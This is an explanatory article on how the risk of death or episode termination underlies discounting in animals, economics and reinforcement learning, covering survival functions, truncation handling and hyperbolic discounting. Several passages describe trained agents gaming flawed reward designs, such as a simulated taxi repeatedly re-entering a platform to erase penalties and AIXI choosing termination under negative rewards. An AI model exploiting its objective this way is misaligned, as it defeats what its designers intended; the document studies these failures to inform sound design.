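# Risk of death and termination as a source of discounting in evolved and trained agents

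## What does the risk of dying have to do with patience?

Discounting means valuing a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. Economists use the idea to describe saving and borrowing, biologists to describe how animals forage, and computer scientists build it into programs that learn from reward. Researchers in all three fields give the same reason for it, among others: an agent that may die before a reward arrives, or whose task may end first, should value that reward less than the same reward now. The death rate then acts like a discount rate. This reasoning is relevant to AI models too, because developers train them partly by reward, in runs that end.

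Suppose an animal can eat 10 grams of food now or wait and eat 12 grams tomorrow. It has a 5% chance of dying overnight whichever it chooses, and we count food it has eaten at full value even if it then dies. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 grams on average, so the animal should wait. If the chance of dying is 20%, waiting is worth only 9.6 grams, and the animal should eat now. In general, waiting is better when (1 − p)V′ is greater than V, where V is the reward now, V′ is the larger reward later and p is the probability of dying in between. This means that p must be below 1 − V/V′, which is one in six in this example.

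The risk of dying compounds over longer delays. If it is 5% a day, 12 grams of food three days from now are worth about 10.3 grams today, and 12 grams four days from now about 9.8. So the animal should wait three days for the larger meal but not four. It prefers earlier food only because it might die while waiting.

Time preference is how much more an agent values a reward now than the same reward later, whatever the cause. The risk of dying is one of several causes. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which will eat the fruit ripe or unripe, may arrive first and leave the blackbird alive but with nothing. Collection risk covers both losing the reward and dying before receiving it, and the same arithmetic applies to each. If the two risks are independent and constant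 over time, their rates add, so an observer cannot tell from the bird's choices alone how much of its impatience comes from the risk of losing the fruit and how much from the risk of being killed.

Waiting beside the bush also uses the blackbird's energy and keeps it from food elsewhere, even if the raspberries are certain to ripen. This loss affects the choice differently from a risk of death. If both rewards become ten times larger, a constant risk of death leaves the choice unchanged, but a fixed loss from waiting matters less. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that experiments suggest birds become more willing to wait when both payoffs grow. A fixed loss from waiting explains this, but a constant risk of death alone does not.

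### From a death rate to a discount factor

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the agent dies or the episode ends, given that it has lasted until then. Because of that condition, the hazard can be very high at an age when few people die, such as 105, which few people reach. The survival function s(t) is the probability that the agent is still alive, or the episode still running, after time t. The discount function gives the weight on a reward as a function of its delay.

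If an agent cares only about expected reward and has no other reason to hurry, its discount function is the same as its survival function, s(t), which gives the probability that it survives to time t. A reward r at delay t is therefore worth s(t) × r. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) sets this out, following earlier work by Peter Sozou.

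Now let the hazard be constant and known. Over a short interval Δt, the agent loses a fraction λΔt of whatever chance of survival it had left:

s(t + Δt) ≈ s(t) × (1 − λΔt)

As the interval shrinks, this becomes the differential equation ds/dt = −λs(t). The agent is alive at the start, so s(0) = 1, and the only solution is

s(t) = e^(−λt)

Next, count time in whole steps. Each step multiplies survival by the same number, e^(−λ). Call that number γ, and

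s(t) = e^(−λt) = γ^t, with γ = e^(−λ) and λ = −ln γ

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step of delay. If discounting reflects mortality, γ is the chance of surviving a step and 1 − γ is the chance of ending during it. The chance of ending is always below the hazard rate λ, because an agent that dies early in a step cannot die again later in it. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1 per step gives a 9.5% chance of ending per step. The difference hardly matters when the hazard rate is small.

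If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that has survived a thousand steps has the same prospects of survival as it did at the start. Its ranking of two future rewards therefore does not change as both draw nearer, as is also the case with exponential discounting. If the hazard rate is uncertain, the discount function takes other shapes, including the hyperbolic 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at short delays and more slowly at long ones.

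The table below converts between these quantities. The expected number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), counting the step on which the run ends. The half-life is ln(1/2)/ln γ, a formula that *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses for the horizon of a discounting agent. The last column uses the definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a horizon long enough to include all but a chosen fraction of the total weight, here 5%. In the human rows, a step is one year, and the hazards are provisional American death rates for 2025 from *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026).

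| Case | Discount factor γ | Chance of ending per step | Expected steps | Half-life in steps | Steps holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 6.6 | 29 |
| A common textbook value | 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| Shallow discounting | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| US residents aged 35–44 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 490 | 339 | 1,466 |
| US residents aged 85 and older | 0.88 | 12% | 8.3 | 5.4 | 24 |

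With γ = 0.99, half of all runs have ended by step 69, but the average run lasts 100 steps because a few go on much longer. About 37 in 100 reach step 100. The time horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step as well as on γ. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second, for which γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps, or two seconds.

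The figure of another 490 years for a 40-year-old would hold only if the hazard stayed at its early-middle-age level, but the hazard rises steeply later in life. Ahmad and colleagues report 14 deaths per 100,000 among children aged 5 to 14 and nearly 12,800 per 100,000 among people aged 85 and older, more than 900 times as many. A constant λ therefore describes a person's risk fairly well over a year or two but badly over a lifetime.

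The middle-aged row also gives a first idea of how much impatience mortality can explain. A 40-year-old who discounted only for the risk of death, and did not care about heirs, would be indifferent between $100 today and about $100.20 in a year. Someone that age who asks for much more than that has other reasons for discounting.

### Organisms and trained agents

In biology, this idea is part of life-history theory, which studies how organisms divide limited resources between growth, survival and reproduction. Energy that goes into offspring this season cannot also go into repairing tissue or fighting infection, a trade-off that *Stay social, stay young* describes for humans as well as other species. The benefits of repair come later, and only if the animal is still alive. Extrinsic mortality, meaning death from causes that the organism's own allocation of effort cannot change, is therefore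 central to the theory. *Trade-offs between acquired and innate immune defenses in humans* gives the usual prediction that species in dangerous environments should put more into reproducing now and less into a durable body. This choice has the same structure as the earlier one between 10 and 12 grams of food, with offspring as the reward. It may involve no deliberation, since natural selection can favour one allocation over another even in a plant.

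Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then enters a new state and may return a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to end. It may stop when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the exit of a maze, after which a new episode can begin. Episodes can vary in length, and Murphy gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, which depends on what the chatbot and the user each write. Other tasks run for a fixed number of steps, and some never end. For these endless tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the designer can discount future rewards or maximise the average reward per step.

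When adding up the rewards, the designer multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner.

Agents can be trained with a discount factor γ even when they face no real danger. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that when discounting is truly part of the problem, γ can represent either a preference for earlier reward or random termination that the agent's actions do not affect, such as a robot being shut down or an organism dying. If the chance of termination is constant, a policy has the same value whether termination is modelled directly or through γ, but this equivalence can fail when the agent's actions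 change the risk. Designers also use γ for mathematical convenience, because it keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task without end, so a program trained with γ = 0.99 may never have faced a 1% risk of termination.

With a fixed time limit, by contrast, the hazard is zero until the last step, when the episode is certain to end. If the designer sets γ = 1, which Murphy notes is possible when the length is known, rewards count in full through the final step and not at all afterward, a pattern that no single discount factor can produce.

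### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities when they discuss how far ahead an agent looks, and these quantities are easy to confuse.

One is the weight that the training objective gives to delayed reward. The last three columns of the table are alternative measures of this weight. Anyone who knows the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode can calculate it without examining the agent.

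An agent's effective planning horizon is the delay beyond which consequences no longer noticeably affect its choices. It is a property of behaviour, so an experimenter has to measure it by offering choices and varying the delays, as in experiments with pigeons. Reinforcement-learning papers often use the similar phrase "effective horizon" for a property of the objective, so the two terms are easy to confuse.

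The task time horizon measures a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the result does not measure how long a model can act on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's creators describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate.

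This is the horizon that news reports cover. METR's latest update on it is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update finds that the leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

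None of that measures how a model weighs a delayed consequence. In visual computer use, the METR note puts task time horizons at 40 to 100 times below those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly, which has nothing to do with patience. The time horizon scale also doesn't behave like a scale of delay. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

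How much an agent values the future, how far ahead it plans, and how long a task it can complete don't always go together. A program at the start of training may have an objective that counts the distant future in full, yet be unable to complete any task. A capable model might finish a week-long programming job by repeatedly taking the step that looks best, without planning further ahead, if the state of the code always makes clear what to do next.

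It is harder to say how the objective relates to the agent's choices. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* says that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a rule of thumb even for an agent that maximises its objective perfectly. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 8% of its weight, so such an agent would still choose it over an immediate reward if it were 14 times as large. Real agents do not maximise perfectly. The discount factor determines which policy would score best, but training may never find that policy. The agent might look less far ahead than its objective rewards, because distant consequences are hard to learn from, or further, because it has habits learned elsewhere.

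Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that evolution gives animals urges that lead to the right choice in the average situation they are likely to meet, but that can mislead them when payoffs come at unusual times. An animal's patience would then depend on both the conditions its ancestors evolved in and the dangers it currently faces. For trained agents, the corresponding question is whether the weight that the objective gives to delayed reward determines how far into the future rewards still affect the agent's choices.

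## When is a chance of termination the same as a discount factor?

A single delayed reward is worth its size times the chance of surviving to collect it. But an agent in training earns many rewards, and which ones it earns depends on its actions, so the equivalence between termination and discounting has to hold for whole policies.

Every policy has the same value in the following two versions of a task. In the first, the episode never ends and the designer multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. In the second, the designer discounts nothing, but after each step the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent has done, and the agent receives no reward after that.

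To prove this, choose any policy and any starting state. Let r_t be the reward that the policy earns at step t if the episode is still running, with the first step numbered 0, and let N be the last step of the episode. Let I_t equal 1 if the episode reaches step t and 0 if it does not. The total reward is then

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_N = Σ I_t r_t

where the sum on the right runs over all t from 0 to infinity. To reach step t, the episode has to continue t times in a row, each time with probability γ, so I_t is γ^t on average. The end also comes independently of the agent's actions and rewards, which means that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

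E[I_t r_t] = γ^t E[r_t]

Adding up over all t gives

E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_N] = Σ γ^t E[r_t]

The left side is the undiscounted value with termination, and the right side is the discounted value without it. (Taking the average inside the infinite sum is valid if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.) Since the equality holds for any policy, the two versions rank policies identically, so they have the same best policy.

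Fedus and colleagues reach the same result through the transition probabilities. They multiply the probability of every move from one state to the next by γ, so the probabilities of moving on from a state sum to γ instead of 1. The remaining 1 − γ is the chance that the episode ends. The probability of any path of t moves is therefore multiplied by γ^t.

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the equivalence between termination and discounting to Derman in 1970 and add that it holds only in expectation. If an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is always 100. If each step instead has a 1% chance of being the last, the undiscounted total is 100 on average, but one episode in a hundred ends after the first step with a total reward of 1.

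A task can have both a discount and a real chance of ending. Suppose the designer sets γ = 0.99 and the episode also has a 1% chance of ending after each step. A reward t steps ahead has a weight of 0.99^t × 0.99^t, or 0.9801^t, so the effective horizon, 1/(1 − 0.9801), is about 50 steps instead of 100. Anyone who reads only the discount factor in the training code would overestimate the horizon by about a factor of two.

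### Episodes of any length

The proof does not need a constant chance of ending. For any distribution of episode lengths, the average of I_t is the chance that the episode reaches step t, so the survival function replaces γ^t. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, study cases such as an online platform, where the lengths of visits vary but follow a predictable distribution. In their model, each episode has a random length that is set at the start and unknown to the agent.

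If half of all episodes last 10 steps and half last 100, rewards in the first 10 steps count in full, rewards in steps 11 to 100 count half, and later ones count for nothing. These weights add up to 55, which is also the average length. Conversely, any discount function that starts at 1, never rises, and eventually falls to zero is the survival function of some distribution of lengths. Mandal and colleagues require the weights to have a finite sum, so that the average length is finite and the best policy is well defined. This excludes the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + h), where h is the step number, but allows 1/h².

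With an arbitrary distribution, the best policy may depend on how long the episode has already run. In the example, an agent at step 10 has a 50% chance of being cut off, while an agent at step 11 is certain to reach step 100. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm handles this by discounting each step by the chance of continuing from that step, which in the example is 0.5 at step 10, 0 at step 100 and 1 at every other step. They warn that planning for the average length, though simpler, fails when a few episodes are extremely long. In the example, the agent would plan for 55 steps, although every episode lasts either 10 or 100.

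The chance of ending can also depend on what the agent does. White (2016), in *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, lets the discount factor vary with the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. Each reward is weighted by the product of the factors on the way to it. Constant discounting uses the same factor everywhere, and an episode ends with a transition whose factor is zero.

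Attaching the discount factor to a transition rather than a state distinguishes finishing an episode from stepping back into the starting state. In White's example, the agent starts at the left of a three-state corridor and finishes by stepping right from the last state, which returns it to the start for a new episode. If the discount factor of zero that marks termination belonged to the starting state, stepping back into that state from the middle of the corridor would also count as finishing. Attaching the zero only to the final move avoids this.

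If each transition has its own discount factor, equal to the chance of surviving that transition, the proof by Fedus and colleagues still holds, except that each probability has its own multiplier. A hazard that the agent can influence therefore has an exact equivalent in discounting, but the designer has to set a discount factor for each transition instead of using one constant γ.

Some discount factors cannot be interpreted as survival probabilities. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) starts from seven axioms of rational choice and derives a discount factor that depends on state and action. This factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A survival probability cannot exceed 1, so a risk of death alone cannot produce some of the preferences that satisfy these axioms.

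### When the agent can change the risk

Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. The careful policy earns 1 per step, and the episode continues after each step with probability 0.99. The risky policy earns 1.5 per step, but the episode continues with probability 0.98. On average, the careful policy lasts 100 steps and earns 100, while the risky one lasts 50 steps and earns 75.

| Objective | Careful policy | Risky policy |
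|---|---|---|
| Real termination, no discount | 100 | 75 |
| Fixed discount of 0.99, no termination | 100 | 150 |
| Real termination and a discount of 0.99 | 50.25 | 50.34 |
| Real termination, with 1 subtracted from every reward | 0 | 25 |

A fixed discount of 0.99 reverses the ranking because it gives both policies the same horizon, and the risky one earns more per step. Under any fixed discount γ, the risky policy is worth one and a half times as much as the careful one.

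In the third row, the agent can be cut off and the designer has also set γ = 0.99, and the risky policy comes out very slightly ahead. Adding a discount to a real hazard can make an agent more willing to take fatal risks, because it has less future value to lose. A careful agent without discounting expects about 100 in future reward, so one extra percentage point of risk reduces that by about 1, which is more than the 0.5 it would gain. With the discount, the expected future is worth only about 50, so the loss is about 0.5, nearly the same as the gain.

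Ribera Borrell and colleagues express the undiscounted value as the expected number of steps times the average reward per step. An agent can raise this value by getting more reward per step or by lasting longer. They show that the expected number of steps also appears as a factor in one standard formula for improving a policy. Many implementations leave this factor out, which changes the size of each update but not its direction. The effect on size varies during training as the expected number of steps changes. In most of their experiments, the corrected formulas clearly improved performance, especially the speed of learning.

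### When each step costs something

The proof also assumes that the agent receives no reward after termination, so termination has a value of zero. That is worse than continuing if every step gives a positive reward, and better if every step gives a negative one.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c times the expected length of the episode to a policy's value. If no action affects the length, every policy's value changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent can affect the length, a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones. In the example above, the ranking reverses once the designer subtracts more than 0.5 from each reward. The last row of the table shows the result of subtracting 1.

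*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this for AIXI, a theoretical, uncomputable agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can sum to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. It proves that dying has the same value as entering a permanent state with zero reward. A version of the agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but chooses it whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

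The same thing happens in very small tasks. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two three-state tasks in which the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to stay in the first and leave in the second. The tests target a common coding error in imitation learning algorithms that infer a reward from demonstrations, which is to give terminal states a value of zero. Depending on the sign of the inferred reward, the agent then tends to end episodes early or to drag them out. If that tendency happens to suit the task, the algorithm looks better than it is.

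In a more elaborate case from White's paper, a simulated taxi was penalized for each step and had to collect and deliver a passenger. When the designer attached a discount of zero to the pickup platform, instead of to the act of picking someone up, the taxi collected its passenger and then repeatedly drove out of the platform and back in. Each re-entry removed all later penalties from its calculations, so it never made the delivery.

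Designers of simulated walking tasks often stop an episode when the robot leaves a desired region, which can speed up training considerably. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) says the danger of combining this with negative rewards is underemphasized. The usual remedies are a penalty for terminating or an "alive bonus" for each step before the end. In the formula above, the alive bonus is a positive c, so its size determines how much the agent gains from surviving another step.

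Rewards learned from human choices have a related problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a common method that fits a function to people's preferences between pieces of behaviour and then uses it as a reward. Adding a constant to this function leaves the fit unchanged, so the data do not determine the constant. But if episodes vary in length, the constant can determine whether the agent should try to finish. One solution is to explicitly treat the end of an episode as an endless series of steps with zero reward. Some earlier researchers instead gave every episode the same length, so the agent could not choose when to finish.

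### When the spread of outcomes matters

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. With discounting, the total is always 100. If each step instead carries a 1% chance of termination, the total still averages 100, but half of all episodes yield 69 or less. An agent that cares only about the average would turn down a guaranteed 80 in both cases. A risk-averse agent might accept the 80 under termination but turn it down under discounting.

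Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, make this precise with the entropic risk measure,

ERM(X) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]

where X is the total reward and β sets how strongly the agent dislikes bad outcomes. As β approaches zero the measure becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the worst possible outcome. In their example every step costs 0.2, and the discount factor or the chance of continuing is 0.9. The average total is −2 in both versions. With discounting it is −2 every time, so β makes no difference. With termination an unlucky agent may go on paying for 50 steps and lose 10. The formula then gives about −2.7 at β = 0.25 and −6.1 at β = 0.5, and above roughly 0.53 the value is infinitely bad.

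For a cautious agent, the bad outcome here is a long episode, because each step carries a penalty. If each step brought a reward instead, the bad outcome would be a short one.

Risk aversion also affects whether the best policy changes over time. Discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles, and because the entropic measure is sensitive to the size of the stakes, the agent should become less cautious as the episode goes on. Under termination, the stakes stay the same size until the episode ends. Su and colleagues prove that a single unchanging policy is optimal in this case if the best achievable value is finite. They conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to represent termination for a risk-averse agent. This objection does not apply directly to most reinforcement learning, which maximises the average return.

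### When the end comes at a fixed time

The general proof also covers a fixed time limit, but the best policy then depends on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. The agent starts in the first state, where it can stay and receive nothing or jump to the second state and receive a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends there until the episode ends.

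If the game lasts exactly 10 steps, the agent should wait for nine and jump on the tenth. If the game instead has a 10% chance of ending after each step, it still lasts 10 steps on average, but the agent should never jump, because jumping earns 1 and then loses 9 on average. Jumping at the last moment is worthwhile only if the agent knows when the game will end.

The agent can follow the right policy only if it knows how much time is left. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell step 1 from step 10, so the best it can do is wait forever. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend including the remaining time in what the agent observes whenever the limit is part of the task. They tested this with a car stuck nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends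 the episode. An agent that observed the remaining time learned to overtake more or less often depending on the time and distance left. Agents that didn't observe it settled on various fixed mixtures of the two actions, none of them optimal.

In another task, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward within 300 steps. When it had access to the clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the paper calls a "photo finish". This is the right policy if nothing happens after step 300, but if the simulation continued, the robot would be on the floor.

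Designers often cut episodes short to give the agent fresh starts and more varied experience, even when the task has no deadline. An end that is part of the task, such as a fall, is called a termination, while a cut imposed from outside, such as a time limit set for the designer's convenience, is called a truncation. An algorithm that estimates values should treat the two differently.

Many algorithms do not wait for the end of an episode to learn how good a state was. After each step they move their estimate for the old state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the new state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. The target should be:

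- the reward alone, at a termination, because nothing more will come;
- the reward plus γ times the value of the new state, at a truncation, because the task would have continued;
- the reward alone, at a deadline that belongs to the task, with the remaining time included in what the agent observes.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step in an endless task where every state looks alike, γ is 0.99, and the designer cuts each episode after 200 steps. The correct value is 100. If the algorithm wrongly treats the cut as a termination, one update in 200 has a target of 1 and the rest have a target of 1 + 0.99V, where V is the current estimate. The estimate settles at about 67, the solution to V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.995 × V. The time limit acts as an extra 0.5% chance of termination per step, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.985.

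In real tasks the false hazard also depends on behaviour. As agents learn to stay upright for longer, they reach the time limit more often and their value estimates get worse. Pardo and colleagues say this is why, in the standard robot simulations, agents without a clock often kept pace at first with agents that had one, then stopped improving.

Handling truncation correctly made a large difference when the aim was to keep going. The one-legged robot, trained in episodes of only 200 steps but with bootstrapping at the cutoff, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Short training episodes therefore do not by themselves impose a short horizon. The horizon depends on whether the algorithm treats the cutoff as the end of all reward or estimates the reward that would have followed. The same question applies to token limits in language-model training.

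### The same best policy, but different experience

Even when termination and discounting lead to the same best policy, they give a learning algorithm different data. With a real 1% chance of ending after each step, only about 100 of 10,000 episodes (1%) reach step 458. With γ = 0.99 and no termination, all 10,000 reach it, but rewards at that step are given about 1% of their full weight.

Termination and discounting give the same averages, but estimates under termination are less precise. If rewards at step 458 vary around zero, the random error in estimating their contribution is ten times larger under termination. Matching the precision of discounting would take about 100 times as many episodes, although terminated episodes are shorter and so take less computation.

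Termination samples states in the same proportions as discounting. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) proves that if an observer has a constant chance of stopping a process after each step, the state at the stopping time follows the discounted distribution of future states. An algorithm that learns equally from every step of a terminating task therefore gives late states the same small total weight as the discounted objective does.

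Algorithms that discount future reward usually don't give later steps less weight in training. In an actor–critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates future reward. In theory, the designer should multiply the actor's update at step t by γ^t. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that practitioners usually omit this factor while keeping γ in the critic. With γ = 0.99, an update at step 458 then counts about 100 times as much as it should. An agent trained this way gets a lot of practice late in long episodes, whereas one trained under real termination gets hardly any, even if γ is 0.99 in both cases.

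The omission is often harmless or even helpful, but not always. Zhang and colleagues built test environments in which the sign of the reward flips after a certain step, so that late experience differs from early experience, and the correctly weighted version did better there. They also tested critics with discount factors from 0.95 to 1 on simulated robots. When they scored the agents on undiscounted reward, the best discount factor was always below 1. This is partly because a shorter horizon makes the critic's targets less noisy, which has nothing to do with termination. They also found evidence that a shorter horizon makes useful internal representations easier to learn.

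An agent that has to estimate the hazard during a single life only ever observes its own survival. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero the longer it lives, whatever the true risk, because it treats each danger it survives as evidence that the world is safe. It would therefore end up hardly discounting for death, although it may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Training over many episodes avoids this bias as long as the episodes that ended early stay in the data.

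## Why does uncertainty about the hazard change the shape of discounting?

Exponential discounting fits an agent that faces a known, constant hazard. Often the hazard is constant but unknown. An animal arriving in a new valley does not know how many predators live there, and a program may not know when its episodes will end, for instance if the designer sets a random token budget. Such an agent should average its chance of survival over all the hazards it considers possible. Each hazard gives an exponential survival curve, but the average of these curves is not exponential.

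Suppose half of all valleys have a hazard of 0.01 per day and the other half 0.2. An animal that cannot tell them apart has about a 10% chance of dying on the first day. After 50 days, 61% of the animals in safe valleys are still alive, but only about 1 in 22,000 of those in dangerous ones. Almost every survivor therefore lives in a safe valley and has a 1% chance of dying the next day. An animal that has just arrived should discount heavily between today and tomorrow, but only slightly between day 50 and day 51.

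The economist Martin Weitzman proved that if an agent averages several exponential discount curves, its discount rate falls steadily with delay towards the lowest rate in the mixture. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) restates this result and gives an example in which rates of 1%, 2% and 3% are equally likely. The combined rate starts at 2%, is about 1.4% at a delay of 100, and approaches 1%.

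### From an exponential prior to a hyperbola

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed which belief about the hazard produces the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), which psychologists often fit to the choices of people and pigeons. The belief is an exponential distribution with mean k. Low hazards are the most likely, and high ones are possible but rare:

p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

The chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) under this distribution:

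s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

where λ runs from 0 to infinity. The integral of e^(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, so

s(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

If k = 0.05, an agent that is uncertain about the hazard gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of 1/6, or 0.167. An agent that knows the hazard is exactly 0.05 gives it a weight of e^(−5), or 0.007, about 25 times smaller. At a delay of one step, the two weights are almost the same, 0.952 and 0.951.

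Uncertainty about the hazard makes the agent more patient at every delay if the average hazard stays the same. An agent with a known hazard of 0.05 per step has less than a 1% chance of being alive at step 100. Lowering the hazard to zero raises that chance to 100%, while doubling the hazard lowers it by less than one percentage point. An agent that considers those two hazards equally likely therefore expects about a 50% chance of being alive at step 100, even though its average hazard is still 0.05.

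Other beliefs about the hazard give other discount curves. Fedus and colleagues work out the curve for a uniform distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, which has mean α/β and gives the discount function 1/(1 + t/β)^α. Sozou's exponential distribution is the case α = 1. A smaller α means more uncertainty relative to the mean. The average hazard is 0.05 in every row of this table.

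| Belief about the hazard | Discount function | Weight at t = 10 | Weight at t = 100 | Weight at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.05 | e^(−0.05t) | 0.607 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| Gamma, α = 2 | 1/(1 + t/40)² | 0.640 | 0.082 | 0.001 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.1 | (1 − e^(−0.1t))/(0.1t) | 0.632 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + 0.05t) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.020 |
| Gamma, α = 0.5 | 1/√(1 + t/10) | 0.707 | 0.302 | 0.100 |

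At long delays, the weight depends mostly on how much probability the agent assigns to hazards close to zero. This is why the uniform distribution gives less weight than the gamma distribution with α = 2 at a delay of 10, but more at a delay of 100.

If hazards follow an exponential distribution, a few agents have hazards so low that the average lifetime is infinite. This is true even with k = 0.05, when half of all agents die by step 20. Mandal and colleagues exclude the hyperbola for this reason. Schultheis and colleagues prove that, under the gamma distribution, an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite total value if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the total is infinite for a constant positive reward. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only episodes that end.

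### Would such an agent change its mind?

Researchers often use the hyperbola to explain why people change their minds as a reward approaches. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

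These people are answering two different questions on the same day, so they have not changed their minds. They would change their minds if they chose to wait for day 366 and then took the smaller sum when day 365 came. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that researchers use the term "hyperbolic discounting" for both patterns. Sozou's derivation explains why the two answers differ on the same day, but it does not explain the later change of mind if the agent learns from its own survival.

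Suppose an animal with k = 0.05 can have 10 grams of food now or 12 grams in 8 days. The later meal is worth 12/1.4 = 8.6 grams, so the animal should eat the 10 grams now. If the choice is instead between 10 grams on day 100 and 12 grams on day 108, the meals are worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 12/6.4 = 1.88 grams, so the animal should plan to wait.

Now suppose the animal is still alive on day 100. Survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so the animal updates its belief by multiplying the probability of each hazard λ by e^(−100λ), the chance of surviving 100 days at that hazard. The result is again an exponential distribution, but with a mean of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The 12 grams are now worth 12/(1 + 0.0083 × 8), or 11.25 grams, and the animal still waits.

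In general, an agent that has survived to time t has the average hazard k/(1 + kt). The chance that it survives a further time τ is

s(t + τ)/s(t) = (1 + kt)/(1 + kt + kτ) = 1/(1 + k′τ), with k′ = k/(1 + kt)

As time passes, the agent's discount function stays hyperbolic but becomes flatter. The ratio between the weights of two future dates doesn't change, so the agent's later choices agree with its original plan.

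Unlike AIXI's falling estimate of its own risk, this estimate is accurate if the agent's initial distribution is accurate. Of 10,000 animals with hazards drawn from that distribution, about 1,670 are alive on day 100, and the survivors' hazards average 0.0083.

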